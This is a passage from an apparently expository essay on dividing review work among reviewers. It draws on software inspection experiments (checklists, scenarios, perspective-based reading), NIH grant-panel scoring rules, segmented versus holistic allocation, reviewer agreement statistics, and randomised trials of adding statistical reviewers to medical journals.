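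### Unrelated changes and connected ones

Di Biase's team separated two jobs that had little to do with each other. This is the safest kind of split because the pieces have few connections where an error could go unnoticed. Splitting connected work is much riskier. If one reviewer had received the function that moves a column and another had received the code that calls it, each would have read a few sensible lines and approved them. The 76% detection rate for that error was possible because both halves were in the same 31 lines.

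In the calculator app, multiplication and division each have four layers, so each feature has three places where one layer hands something to the next, making six in total. Dividing the work by layer puts the two sides of every handoff in different parts. Dividing it by feature keeps each handoff within one part and separates only what the two features share, such as the code that checks what the user typed. Dividing by feature looks clearly better for finding cross-part errors, but dividing by layer lets a database expert review all of the database work.

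Google's guide suggests making splits between layers safer by first defining what the layers will pass to each other and putting that definition in shared code. If the definition lists the old position first, for example, a reviewer can spot a call that gets the order wrong without seeing the other layer's code. This works only if the definition is right and each reviewer has it.

Ownership by directory can make mismatches between directories easy to miss. If a feature touches two directories, each owner considers the effect on one of them, and the teammate who reads the whole change is best placed to notice a mismatch. If the author splits the change by directory, there may be no one who reads all of it. Google advises authors who do this to tell each set of reviewers about the other change. Chromium asks authors to label all the pieces with the same tracking number, and in later advice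 it recommends a design document that explains the series. These precautions are sensible, but they only enable reviewers to look at the other pieces, and nobody seems to have measured how often reviewers do.

A divided review normally gives different parts of one change to different people, but none of these experiments did so. The argument against splitting connected work is therefore based on reasoning and indirect evidence, mainly Baum's experimental results on errors that involve more than one part.

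### Where to cut and what to show first

For an organiser who has to divide a review now, the evidence supports some working rules, with varying confidence:

- Put unrelated changes in separate pieces. In di Biase's experiment this took no extra time and reduced false alarms, though it did not reveal more defects.
- Keep parts together if they have to agree with each other, even if the piece becomes somewhat longer. Baum's reviewers did well on a cross-part error when both halves were close together in a short change. If the piece would become too long, define what passes between the parts before splitting them, or assign some reviewers to pairs of parts.
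- Aim for pieces of about 100 to 200 lines of code. This is Google's rule of thumb, and no experiment has established a threshold. Baum's results support keeping pieces small, while those of Rahman and colleagues are a reason not to make them as small as possible.
- Put the file that needs the most careful reasoning first, since Fregnan's participants often missed the discount error when its file came last. The number of edited lines is a poor guide to which file that is. When Bagirov and colleagues sorted files that way, the ones that had attracted comments moved up only slightly.
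- Place related files next to each other and tell the reviewer how you ordered them. This follows the principles of Baum and colleagues, which their own experiment neither confirmed nor refuted.
- If two people review the same piece, have them start from different files. Nobody has tested this, but an alphabetical list encourages both to neglect the same file, and Fregnan's results suggest that they won't notice they are doing it.

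## Giving each reviewer a different kind of error to look for

An organiser can have several people read the same pages, each looking for a different kind of error, instead of giving each person different chapters. Someone who checks every angle in the aircraft design would read both the navigation and the steering chapters, and would have a good chance of noticing the mismatch. Someone else could check the same chapters for vague wording. This takes more reading time than splitting by chapter, so it is worthwhile only if people with separate tasks find more errors than the same number of people who all look for everything.

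### Active design reviews

Parnas and Weiss called their version of this idea active design review. They used it while the Naval Research Laboratory was redeveloping the flight software of the A-7E, a Navy aircraft.

The designers begin by writing down their assumptions. One function in the A-7E software reported whether the system was in a particular mode of operation. Such a function makes sense only if the software can always determine the mode and if mode changes are, for practical purposes, instantaneous. A reader could easily read the function's description without thinking of either condition, so the designers stated both in a separate list, where an engineer who couldn't read a program could still object that one was false. Another list described how programmers should not use that part of the software. The lists repeat information from the rest of the document so that reviewers can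 check the two versions for contradictions.

The organisers then define several narrow reviews, and decide what expertise each one needs before they pick anybody. They used these four, among others, for the software that handled the aircraft's devices:

| Review | What the reviewer checks | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the assumptions about a device would hold for any likely replacement | An expert on such devices, who need not be a programmer |
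| B | Whether the assumptions include everything that other programs need to use the device well | A programmer who has worked with such devices |
| C | Whether the assumptions agree with the functions described, and are enough to make them work | An avionics programmer with a logical mind |
| D | Whether other programs can meet all their requirements with only the functions on offer | A programmer who has worked with such devices |

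Parnas and Weiss thought reviewers who knew little about the device might have an advantage in review C, presumably because they couldn't fill gaps in the document from memory.

The team reviewed the device software's 23 parts separately. The organisers made sure that every part received every kind of review, but tried not to ask one person to do the same kind for all 23. This divided the work by part as well as by kind of error, so everyone could still have missed a contradiction between two parts.

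Reviewers answer written questions, worded so that nobody can answer them without studying the document. One question in review C is "Which assumptions tell you that this function can be implemented as described?" If asked only whether such an assumption exists, a reviewer could just write "yes." Other questions may require reviewers to write programs that use the design. The designers later read the answers and discuss them with one reviewer or a small group, and may ask the reviewers to defend their answers. According to Parnas and Weiss, people who hesitate to speak in a large meeting often point out problems in these conversations.

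One weakness of the procedure is that the designers write the questions. Designers are unlikely to ask about a problem they haven't thought of, and a reviewer with a narrow task may not look for it unprompted. To reduce the chance of missing such problems, Parnas and Weiss also asked a few people for overall reviews.

They concluded that this method found many more errors than a conventional review would have. But they gave no counts and didn't describe a conventional review of the same design for comparison. The evidence for this comes from later experiments.

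### Checklists, scenarios and perspectives

Software researchers use the term "reading technique" for instructions on what to look for in a document and how to go through it. A common one is the checklist, a set of questions such as "Does the document define all interfaces clearly?" Everyone on the team usually gets the same checklist.

*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes four weaknesses of checklists. The questions often come from records of past defects, so readers may miss whole classes of defect that nobody has recorded. Checklists often have too many questions and little guidance on how to answer them. Readers don't have to document how they reached their answers, so nobody else can repeat the analysis. Every reader has to check everything, which can overwhelm them with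 detail.

In scenario-based reading, each reader follows a different procedure and answers a few questions along the way. Some scenarios cover a single class of error, such as missing functions. In a variant called perspective-based reading, each reader takes the role of someone who will use the document and produces something that person would need.

Basili, Green and colleagues, in *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, applied this to a 17-page requirements document for a cash machine. One reader acted as a tester and designed tests for each requirement. Another acted as a developer and drafted a high-level design, and a third took the user's side and wrote a user manual. While designing the tests, the tester had to answer five questions about each requirement:

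- Do you have all the information you need to identify what to test and to set the criteria for passing?
- Would another requirement lead to a similar test with a contradictory result?
- Can you be sure that the test will give the correct value in the correct units?
- Could a programmer interpret the requirement in another way, and would that affect the test?
- Does the requirement make sense, given what you know about the application and the general description?

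Suppose the document says only that the machine refuses large withdrawals. The tester can't write a test without knowing how large. The developer needs to know whether the limit is stored in the machine or at the bank, and the user, who is writing the manual, doesn't know what message the customer will see. Each has found a different omission in the same sentence. The question about contradictory results also gives the tester a reason to look for cross-part errors, since the tester can answer it only by comparing requirements.

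### Experiments that favoured separate tasks

In 1995, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili published an experiment in which 16 teams of three graduate students each reviewed two requirements documents, one for a car's cruise control and one for a system that monitors water levels in a steam generator. The researchers knew of 26 faults in the first and 42 in the second, none of them planted. Some teams received only a general description of the types of fault, an approach called ad hoc reading. In others, all three members used the same checklist. In a third group, the scenario teams, one member looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions. Everyone read alone for up to two hours before the team met.

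In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies. In the student experiment, scenario teams found 51% of the faults and the other teams found 35%. In the professional one, scenario teams found 38% and the others 21%. Checklists were no better than ad hoc reading, and among the professionals they did worse.

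The professional result would be weak by itself, because only four of the twelve inspections used scenarios and their detection rates ranged from 27% to 55%. The students' results had the same pattern, which makes it more convincing. The students may have scored higher overall because they were taking a course in formal methods, and much of each document was in a formal notation.

Porter and Votta also measured what the team meetings contributed. At their meetings, student teams found 3.9% of the faults for the first time, but failed to record another 7.2% that one of their members had already found. For the professionals, the figures were 5.0% and 6.7%. The net losses were small enough to be due to chance, so the meetings had no clear effect on the number of faults recorded. Porter and Votta suggest that colleagues may talk a reader out of a real fault, or that the reader may be unable to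 reconstruct it. Forgetting could be a bigger problem in industry, where teams normally meet a week or two after reading, rather than a day or two later as these teams did. The figures don't measure other possible benefits of meetings, such as weeding out false alarms.

Basili and colleagues tested the perspectives with developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, 12 in a 1994 pilot and 14 in the main experiment in 1995. They first reviewed documents using their usual technique, which relied on a set of concerns gathered over the years. Two days later, each developer learned one of the three perspectives and used it to review other documents. The developers worked alone, and the researchers pooled their findings for every possible team of three.

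In the 1995 experiment, these simulated teams found 48% of the defects in two general documents with the usual technique and 62% with perspectives. In documents about NASA's flight software, they found 79% and 85%. Both differences were statistically significant. In the pilot, the gain was smaller for the general documents and almost zero for the NASA ones.

All the participants used the perspectives second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. But not everyone followed the new instructions. One participant said, "I reverted to what I normally do," and the researchers noticed this more among experienced people. The true effect of the perspectives could be larger or smaller than these figures.

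The experiment by Laitenberger and colleagues dealt better with the problem of practice. They trained 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom in three runs of 20. Every developer reviewed one piece of code with a checklist and another with a perspective, and half the groups used the perspective first. The developers worked in pairs. When using perspectives, one member worked out what each function did and compared it with the specification, while the other designed test cases and traced by hand what the code would do with them.

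Pairs found more defects with perspectives than with checklists in all three runs. The reported statistics imply gains of about 13, 9 and 15 percentage points. Longer reading might explain the gain in the first run, where developers spent an average of 146 minutes reading with perspectives and 115 with checklists, but not in the third, where they spent slightly less time with perspectives and the gain was largest. Perspectives also reduced the total time spent per defect, including the meeting. Yet 34 of the 60 developers named the checklist as the easiest technique to use, and only 11 named perspectives. An organiser who asks reviewers which technique they prefer may therefore choose the less effective one.

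### The Osaka experiment

Sabaliauskaite, Matsukawa and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *An Experimental Comparison of Checklist-Based Reading and Perspective-Based Reading*. At Osaka University, 59 third-year students reviewed software designs drawn in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for diagrams. Each student reviewed one of two systems, for running seminars or a hospital, and each system had 15 planted defects. The 21 students who used checklists found 70% of the defects on average. The 38 who used perspectives found 69% and finished about 12 minutes sooner.

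The researchers simulated teams of three and compared the two kinds of team in billions of combinations. The checklist teams did better in every comparison where the difference was statistically significant. However, all the combinations reuse the findings of the same 59 students, so the evidence is weaker than the number of combinations suggests.

The two individual rates also seem to measure different things. Students with checklists examined every diagram, while those with perspectives received only the diagrams relevant to their role. Dividing the average time each group spent by its average time per defect gives a rough number of defects found per student:

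checklist: 62.9 minutes ÷ 6.2 minutes per defect ≈ 10 defects
perspective: 51.3 minutes ÷ 10.2 minutes per defect ≈ 5 defects

Ten of 15 defects is close to the reported 70%, but five of 15 is only 33%. The 69% probably refers to the defects in the diagrams each student received.

If so, the team result is not surprising. Four of the 15 defects were in diagrams that only the student in the user's role saw, and three were in a diagram that only the implementer saw. In a checklist team, all three members looked at these diagrams. If each reader independently has a 70% chance of finding a defect, a single reader misses it 30% of the time, and three readers all miss it about 3% of the time (0.3³).

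The Osaka experiment tested two changes at once, because the perspective teams divided the diagrams as well as the tasks. It is good evidence against reducing the number of people who see each page, but much weaker evidence about giving different tasks to people who all read the same pages. Students using perspectives also took longer per defect, even though they had fewer diagrams to examine, perhaps because they had to complete the exercises as well as answer the questions.

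### Why other results conflict

The difference in what people read doesn't explain every disagreement. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) lists nine earlier experiments on requirements documents, including those at Lucent and NASA. Five favoured scenarios or perspectives, two found no significant advantage, and one found an advantage for the cruise control document but not for the water-level document. The ninth compared two versions of perspective-based reading and found that the more detailed instructions made people slower without significantly increasing the share of defects they found.

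In 1999 Hayes combined five of these experiments, all on scenarios for particular classes of fault, in a meta-analysis. Laitenberger and colleagues report that the pooled result favoured scenarios, but that the size of the effect was very uncertain. Regnell and colleagues recount two possible reasons why the original student experiment and the Lucent one had better results than three European ones. The American participants knew the notation better and were more likely to be familiar with cruise control, which was less common in European cars. Hayes's data were not enough to determine whether either reason was right. Both are plausible, since someone struggling to understand a document has little attention to spare for a new way of reading it.

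However, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues report that a later study, by Wohlin and others in 2002, gathered 21 sets of data from requirements reviews and 10 from code reviews and found that checklists were the most effective technique. But comparing results from separate experiments mixes easy documents with hard ones and strong readers with weak ones, so such a comparison deserves less weight than an experiment in which everyone reviewed the same material.

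Some obvious explanations for the conflict don't work well. Students and professionals got similar results in the two experiments that used the same documents and scenarios. The type of document can't be the whole explanation either, since an experiment that Laitenberger and others published in 2000 also used UML designs, and its three-person perspective teams found 41% more defects than checklist teams. Simulated teams did better with perspectives at NASA and worse at Osaka, so simulation by itself doesn't favour one technique.

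### Whether people with different tasks find different errors

The main argument for separate perspectives is that they reduce overlap, because people with different tasks should find different errors. The NASA results allow a rough check. For the general documents in 1995, an individual found an average of 24.6% of the defects with the usual technique and 32.1% with a perspective. If the members of a team found defects independently of one another, three of them would together find:

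usual technique: 1 − 0.754³ ≈ 57%
perspectives: 1 − 0.679³ ≈ 69%

The simulated teams found 48% with the usual technique and 62% with perspectives, which were 9 points and about 6 points below what would be expected if reviewers' findings were independent. The perspectives may have reduced the overlap a little, but most of the team improvement came from each person finding more.

Regnell and colleagues tested whether reviewers given different perspectives find different defects. They had 30 students at Lund University review either the cash machine document or one for a parking garage, with five students taking each perspective on each document. The perspectives did not differ significantly in how many defects the students found or in which ones. In the parking garage document, the 15 readers found 24 of the 30 known defects. Ten of these were found by readers from all three perspectives,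 and only three by readers from a single perspective.

A test with so few readers could have missed a real difference. The researchers ran a simulation to show that they had enough readers, but it assumed ten readers per perspective on a single document, twice as many as they had.

Their published records of who found what allow a more direct comparison. For the parking garage document, combining the lists of three readers with the same perspective gives 14.3 different defects, averaged over all such groups. Combining the lists of one reader from each perspective also gives an average of 14.3. For the cash machine document, the averages are 15.1 for same-perspective groups and 15.4 for mixed groups, leaving out one reader whose findings are missing from the records. In this experiment, mixing the perspectives made almost no difference to the number of defects found.

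Perspectives may therefore help mainly because they make people do something with the document, such as designing a test or tracing a calculation. Parnas and Weiss worded their questions to make reviewers do this kind of work. The explanation also fits the Bosch experiment, where developers reported understanding the code better when they used a perspective. It is likely but not established, because none of these experiments compared real teams in which everyone had the same active task with teams in which the tasks differed.

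Reviewers may differ more in what they find when each looks for a narrow class of error than when each takes a broad role. According to Regnell and colleagues' summary of the 1995 student experiment, people given scenarios found more of the faults that the scenarios targeted than other readers did. Someone reading as a tester and someone reading as a user both need a general understanding of the cash machine, whereas someone looking for inconsistent data types checks particular places in the document.

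### Errors outside everyone's instructions

Narrower tasks make it more likely that an error falls outside all of them. Porter and Votta estimated that their scenarios covered only about half of the faults that their checklist covered. In the student experiment, readers using scenarios still found about as many of the faults outside their own scenario as people using checklists or no technique. They had the whole document in front of them and apparently wrote down other problems they noticed.

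Taking all the pairs together, developers using perspectives at Bosch found every known defect in three of the six pieces of code and all but one in each of the other three. But at Lund, six of the 30 defects in the parking garage document were missed by all 15 readers, even though together they covered all three perspectives.

These experiments can't fully measure the risk, because researchers count only the errors they know about. Regnell and colleagues counted a reported problem as a false alarm if it wasn't on the original list of defects, though they acknowledged that a few of these reports might have been correct. An error that neither the researchers nor the readers thought of would not affect any detection rate.

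Suppose the cash machine's requirements let customers try as many PINs as they like. The tester can write a clear test for this, the developer can design it easily, and the user will find it convenient. All three can do their jobs properly without objecting, but a thief with a stolen card could keep guessing until one worked. Adding a reader who takes the thief's perspective would solve this problem, but somebody would first have to think of adding one.

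The overall reviews that Parnas and Weiss added are a more general safeguard, though none of the experiments described here measured how many extra errors an overall reviewer finds. An organiser can make these reviews more useful by choosing someone who did not help write the questions and so is less likely to share the designers' blind spots. It also takes little effort to ask every reviewer with a set task to report anything else that looks wrong. All of them should have access to the whole document, because they can't notice an unexpected problem on a page they weren't given.

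## Scoring criteria separately, as grant panels do

Grant agencies usually ask for separate judgments on qualities such as importance and rigour. The NIH has the same reviewers judge all of them, though an agency could give each quality to a different reviewer, much as the scenario teams gave each member a different class of fault.

### How an NIH panel reaches a score

Reviewers used to score five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. For most research projects with due dates from 25 January 2025, the agency regrouped these into three factors, which NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* sets out:

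- Importance covers significance and innovation. Reviewers score it from 1 (best) to 9 (worst).
- Rigour and feasibility covers the approach, and reviewers score it on the same scale.
- Expertise and resources covers the investigators and their environment. It has no score, and reviewers just mark it as appropriate or describe what is missing.

The NIH dropped the score for the third factor to limit the influence of reputation. A reviewer who finds the team adequate isn't allowed to comment on it, so reviewers can't give a famous laboratory extra credit on this factor.

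NIH also tries to keep reviewers' judgment of one factor from affecting their judgment of another. In its guide for reviewers, NIH (2025) gives the example of a study that needs more participants with a disease than are likely to be available, which is a weakness in feasibility. If the team has never recruited such patients, that belongs under expertise. In its training slides, NIH (2025) tells reviewers to assume the necessary expertise and resources are in place when they judge the plan.

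Each assigned reviewer also gives an overall impact score, for how likely the project is to have a lasting and powerful influence on its field. At the meeting, according to NIH's *Reviewer Guide*, the first reviewer speaks for three or four minutes. The other two get three minutes at most, and may say they have nothing to add. Other members then ask questions and offer their own views, aiming for "clarity, not consensus". The assigned reviewers state their final scores, which set a range for everyone else. A member who took no part in the discussion has to give a reason for scoring outside that range.

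A panel has about 20 members, according to *First-Level Peer Review*, so most votes in the final average come from people who did not study the application closely.

The current limit on how many applications panels discuss dates from a backlog caused by the October 2025 government shutdown. Panels now vote to place the middle third in a group called "competitive but not discussed". These applications get three written critiques but no panel score, and NIH's *My Application Was Scored as "Competitive But Not Discussed" During Review* (2026) confirms that staff can still recommend them for funding. Without the panel discussion that these applications used to get, staff have to rely on the critiques.

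In August 2026, the NIH proposed going further by reporting categories instead of scores. Panels would still score the applications they discuss, but nobody outside the review would see the scores. Advisers and officials would learn only whether an application was in the top quarter, the second quarter or neither. The Society for Neuroscience (2026) objected that this would withhold scores from the people who make funding recommendations. In early November, Open Research Funders Group's *ORFG Responds to NIH RFI on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) still described the change as a proposal.

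According to the NIH, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) already avoids reporting a single score in this way. The NSF has also relied more on one official's judgment. Boudreau writes that in the 1970s, a programme director typically collected ratings from four or five outside experts and then decided on the award.

### Dividing by applicant or by criterion

Wang, Baharav and colleagues (2022), in *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, compared two ways of sharing out this kind of work. In holistic allocation, each evaluator judges every criterion for a few applicants. In segmented allocation, each evaluator judges one or a few criteria for many applicants. Suppose that evaluators A, B and C have to assess three people applying to a university. In each cell of this table, the first letter shows who makes the judgment under holistic allocation and the second shows who makes it under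 segmented allocation:

| | Grades | Essay | References |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 | A / A | A / B | A / C |
| Applicant 2 | B / A | B / B | B / C |
| Applicant 3 | C / A | C / B | C / C |

Everyone makes three judgments either way. The NIH uses holistic allocation, since each assigned reviewer considers all three factors.

Under segmented allocation, B reads every essay and can tell which are good compared with the rest. Wang and colleagues call this ability calibration and tested it on 200 online workers. The workers had to imagine 1,000 job applicants with scores between 0 and 300, without knowing how the scores were distributed. Half the workers saw 5 of the scores and half saw 20. They had to say which fifth of the applicants each score belonged to, and an answer one fifth off counted as an error of 1.

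The average error was 1.14 for workers who saw 5 scores and 0.84 for those who saw 20. Someone who put every applicant in the middle fifth would have an average error of

(2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) ÷ 5 = 1.2

so people who saw only five scores did little better than that. Those who saw 20 could go back and correct their earlier answers, but they were still less accurate on the first five (0.95) than on the last five (0.74).

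These workers placed ready-made numbers on a scale and never had to decide whether an essay was good. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that people learn the range by seeing more applicants, but not that they get better at recognising quality. An organiser might get much of the same benefit by showing every reviewer a few typical applications and their scores.

Holistic allocation lets an evaluator stop early. If an applicant's grades are hopeless, A can skip the essay, whereas under segmented allocation B may already be reading it. Wang and colleagues simulated the evaluation of 200 applicants on two criteria, and let the holistic evaluators check the second criterion only for applicants who had done well on the first. When the criteria were highly correlated, these evaluators saved a lot of work and rarely missed the best applicant. They made no mistakes about the criteria they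 did check, so the simulation can't show how often real evaluators would dismiss somebody too early. Organisers of a segmented review can save some of this work by eliminating applicants between rounds, but the review then takes longer.

### Spreading the effects of a biased evaluator

The results on bias, which come from mathematics and simulation, were mixed. One case has two evaluators and two criteria. Half the applicants belong to a disadvantaged group, and every applicant is equally good on both criteria. One evaluator is fair, while the other gives disadvantaged applicants zero on both criteria.

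The best applicant is disadvantaged half the time. Under holistic allocation, the biased evaluator handles that person's whole application half the time, and the person then has no chance. The probability of failing to choose the best applicant is

holistic: ½ × ½ = ¼

Under segmented allocation, every disadvantaged applicant loses one of their two scores. The best of them can now win only by being more than twice as good as the best applicant from the other group. If the probability of this is P, the probability of failing to choose the best applicant is

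segmented: ½ − P

Segmented allocation is better only when P is above ¼, which requires the best applicants to be far ahead of the rest. But if the biased evaluator marks people down on only one of the two criteria, segmented allocation never does worse. Neither system protects disadvantaged applicants in all cases, because the bias affects all of them a little under segmented allocation and some of them severely under the other system.

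Segmented allocation might also reduce bias, because someone who judges only research statements does not need to see the applicants' names. Wang and colleagues did not test this idea, but the working group whose report led to the three factors proposed something similar. According to NIH (2020), it suggested that reviewers could first judge importance and rigour without knowing who had applied, and learn about the investigators and their institution only at a second stage. The same people could carry out both stages.

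### Criteria that depend on one another

Wang and colleagues recommend considering segmented allocation only where people can judge the criteria independently. They don't think peer review usually meets this condition, because reviewers have to read the entire paper. Boudreau goes further and argues that novelty, importance, framing and rigour are inseparable aspects of a single contribution.

Boudreau's point is mainly about experiments, where a researcher can't change a paper's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same. Different people may still be able to judge different qualities. A statistician, for example, can check a calculation without having an opinion on whether the study is worth doing. But the NIH's instructions make a full separation difficult, because reviewers have to weigh the risk that a project will fail against its potential for major advances. Someone who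 judged only feasibility would not know how much risk was worth taking.

Separating the criteria can also hide errors. Suppose an application describes a drug as important because it could reduce deaths by 5%, but proposes a trial large enough to detect only a 50% reduction. The reviewer for importance approves the goal, and the reviewer for rigour approves the sample size because it is right for a 50% reduction. The trial is too small to detect a 5% reduction, but only someone who compares the two sections will notice. This is the same problem as the mismatched angles in the aircraft design, except that the organiser has divided the review by criterion. Sending every reviewer the whole application reduces the risk, but gives them more to read.

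### How far reviewers agree

The second review of NSF proposals mentioned earlier comes from *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), by Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon, which Boudreau describes in detail. The researchers obtained 150 past NSF proposals, 50 each in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The NSF had funded half of them, and the other half had been close competitors. About a dozen new reviewers rated each proposal independently, and the researchers compared their average rating with the NSF's original one.

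Although the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.66, between 25% and 30% of the proposals would have changed sides of the funding line. People often cite this share as evidence that funding is a lottery, but it mostly restates the correlation. If ratings follow a bell curve and half the proposals get funded, the share that changes sides depends only on the correlation, r:

share changing sides = arccos(r) ÷ π

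This gives 30% for a correlation of 0.60 and 27% for 0.66. Tossing a coin for each proposal would move 50%. The two groups therefore agreed much more than chance would predict, but a competitive applicant could still reasonably feel that luck played a part.

The exercise modelled on NIH panels, by Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018), seems much more damning. Forty-three experienced NIH reviewers wrote 83 reviews of 25 cancer research applications. Pier's team calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications rather than between reviewers of the same application. For overall impact it was 0 (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.14), so knowing which application a reviewer had read didn't help predict the score.

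The two results are closer than they look, because Pier's team measured agreement between individuals, while the NSF study compared averages. Averaging cancels out some of the differences between reviewers. If single reviewers have an intraclass correlation of r, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is, by a standard formula,

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Suppose individual NSF reviewers agreed at a level of only 0.2. The average of four or five of them would have a reliability of about 0.53, and the average of twelve would have a reliability of 0.75. The expected correlation between the averages is the square root of the product:

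√(0.53 × 0.75) ≈ 0.63

This is in the middle of the range the NSF study found. Individual reviewers there probably agreed only weakly, at about 0.2, assuming both groups were looking for the same qualities. That is still higher than Pier's result, perhaps because Pier's 25 applications were all strong enough for the NIH to fund eventually, 9 of them after revision.

With three reviewers and the same individual agreement of 0.2, the average score has a reliability of 0.43. If NIH reviewers agree at roughly that level, their preliminary scores are a weak basis for deciding which good applications the panel will discuss. This matters less under the 2026 rules, because the middle third remains eligible for funding.

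Cole's commentary *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations* attributes low agreement to a real lack of consensus at the frontier of every scientific discipline, not to bias or a fault in the review system. This is convincing for importance but less so for rigour, because whether a trial has enough participants has a much clearer answer. Pier's reviewers agreed no better about weaknesses (intraclass correlation 0.02). They may have been wrong about many of the weaknesses, or each may have noticed different real ones. An organiser would want to know which, because adding reviewers would help a great deal in the second case.

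### What discussion changes

In a study published in 2017, Pier and other members of the same team also had four mock panels discuss the same NIH applications. After discussion, agreement rose within each panel but fell between panels. Reviewers apparently moved towards whatever view prevailed in their own panel. If discussion had mainly helped them recognise the better applications, the panels should also have moved closer together.

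The NIH's voting procedure probably encourages this, because three people set the range before anyone else votes. Twenty scores within that range are not twenty independent judgments. The NIH has the review officer look for a reviewer whose scores or critiques differ from the others', and trains chairs to ask questions when a discussion becomes one-sided. These steps may prevent one person from dominating, but they can't show whether the majority is right. Under the 2026 rules, the written summary of a review includes a sentence on how far the panel agreed. Officials should not treat strong agreement as evidence that the judgment is correct.

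### Separate scores and a single impression

Reviewers who give several scores may not be making separate judgments. Under the NIH's earlier system, some reviewers had trouble distinguishing "significance" from "overall impact", according to The Scientist's *NIH reviewers praise new rules*. A reviewer who likes a proposal overall may score it higher on every criterion.

Mahoney's 1977 experiment provides some direct evidence. According to Boudreau, the referees rated the methodology more highly when the results supported the paper's hypothesis, although every version described the same methods. The experiment was small, and the referees were judging a finished paper, so it can't show how strong this effect is in grant review. But it suggests a use for segmented allocation unrelated to calibration, because a reviewer who has seen only the methods can't be swayed by the results. An organiser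 could get a similar benefit more easily by having reviewers submit their score for the methods before they see anything else.

### Combining the scores

Someone also has to turn the separate scores into a decision. The NIH used to leave this to each reviewer, with no formula, and one criterion could overshadow all the others. Two reviewers could agree on every criterion and still disagree about the proposal because, as one reviewer told The Scientist, different people would weight the criteria differently.

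Since 2025 the NIH has had a partial rule. The score for importance limits how good the overall score can be, and the other two factors can only confirm that score or make it worse. Reviewers must not average. Two invented projects show why, bearing in mind that low scores are better:

| Project | Importance | Rigour and feasibility | Average | Best overall score allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial but well designed | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
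| Important but badly designed | 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

Averaging scores across criteria can give a trivial project with good design the same result as an important project with poor design. Under the NIH's rule, good design can't make up for the first project's lack of importance. The important project could in principle still score 2, on a scale where 1 is best, but the reviewer has to judge how much its poor design should count against it.

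Wang and colleagues favour fixed formulas, citing earlier work in which simple ones were often at least as accurate as people's overall judgments. A formula could avoid the NIH's objection to averaging by, for example, using the worse of the two scores. But that would give both of these projects a 6, even if the weakness in the important one affected only a minor part of the plan. A sensible compromise is to apply a fixed rule and let reviewers depart from it if they explain why. The NIH already does something similar in its meetings, where the second and third reviewers have to say if they weighted the factors differently. Reports of specific errors need other rules, because averaging could hide a fatal flaw that only one person had noticed.

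### Agreement and missed errors

Nobody knows a proposal's true quality when a panel meets, so researchers check the panel's judgment against proxies such as later publications and citations. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, describes how Park, Lee and Kim (2015) compared NIH projects that scored well enough for normal funding with lower-scoring projects funded by stimulus money. The higher-scoring projects produced 13% more publications on average, so the scores seem to contain some useful information, though the difference is modest.

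Comparisons of panels' scores with later publications include only funded projects. *Does peer review choose the best science?*, from Science in the Classroom, presents a large study of about 130,000 successful applications. An excellent proposal that a panel wrongly rejected may leave no publications to count. Publications are also a poor measure of missed errors, because scientists can publish and cite a study for years before anyone notices that its statistics are wrong.

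Cole's and Pier's teams measured agreement, and Wang's measured how well people placed numbers on a scale. None of them planted errors in proposals, so their results can't show whether scoring criteria separately helps reviewers find mistakes. Researchers could test this by planting local and cross-part errors, then comparing reviewers who judge every criterion for a few proposals with reviewers who judge one criterion for many. Those who judge one criterion might well find more of the local errors but fewer of the cross-part ones, like the undersized drug trial.

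## Adding a specialist or a separate narrow check

A statistician would probably notice that a trial was too small to detect a 5% reduction in deaths. An editor who receives a paper on such a trial can ask the usual reviewers to check the statistics along with everything else, or add a reviewer who concentrates on them. In *How often do leading biomedical journals use statistical experts* (2020), a survey of editors with 71 respondents, substantial majorities thought that statistical review added considerably to ordinary review. Medical journals have tested this belief by randomly assigning manuscripts to receive an extra reviewer.

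### Statisticians at a Spanish journal

Boudreau describes an early trial by Arnau and colleagues (2003) at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical weekly. They randomly assigned 43 manuscripts either to the usual clinical reviewers or to those reviewers plus a statistician. Assessors who did not know which group a manuscript was in scored it before and after revision. Manuscripts assigned a statistician improved by about 1.35 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. By mistake, a statistician had reviewed four of the manuscripts meant only for clinical reviewers. The difference became statistically significant when the researchers regrouped the manuscripts by the review they actually received, but this gave up the main benefit of random assignment, because those four may have differed from the rest.

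Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, ran a larger trial at the same journal and also tested a cheaper alternative. Every manuscript went to two clinical reviewers. Some also went to a statistical reviewer, and for some the journal sent the clinical reviewers a checklist of what a paper should report. Two assessors rated 36 aspects of each manuscript from 1 to 5, so the total could range from 36 to 180. The 115 manuscripts started at an average of 84.5 and improved by these amounts:

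| | No checklist | Checklist suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinical reviewers | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Two clinical reviewers and a statistician | 9.1 | 11.3 |

Adding a statistician raised the score by 5.5 points, while suggesting a checklist raised it by 0.9, which could be due to chance. The 5.5-point gain is equivalent to raising five or six of the 36 ratings by one point each. It is under 4% of the scale's range, but it more than doubled the usual improvement.

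The published 95% confidence interval for the statistician's effect, 4.3 to 6.7, looks too narrow. The improvements had a standard deviation of 6.4, and the trial compared 55 manuscripts with 60, which gives

standard error ≈ 6.4 × √(1/55 + 1/60) ≈ 1.2

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so it should run from roughly 3 to 8. The effect is still clearly above zero, but the estimate is less precise than it appears.

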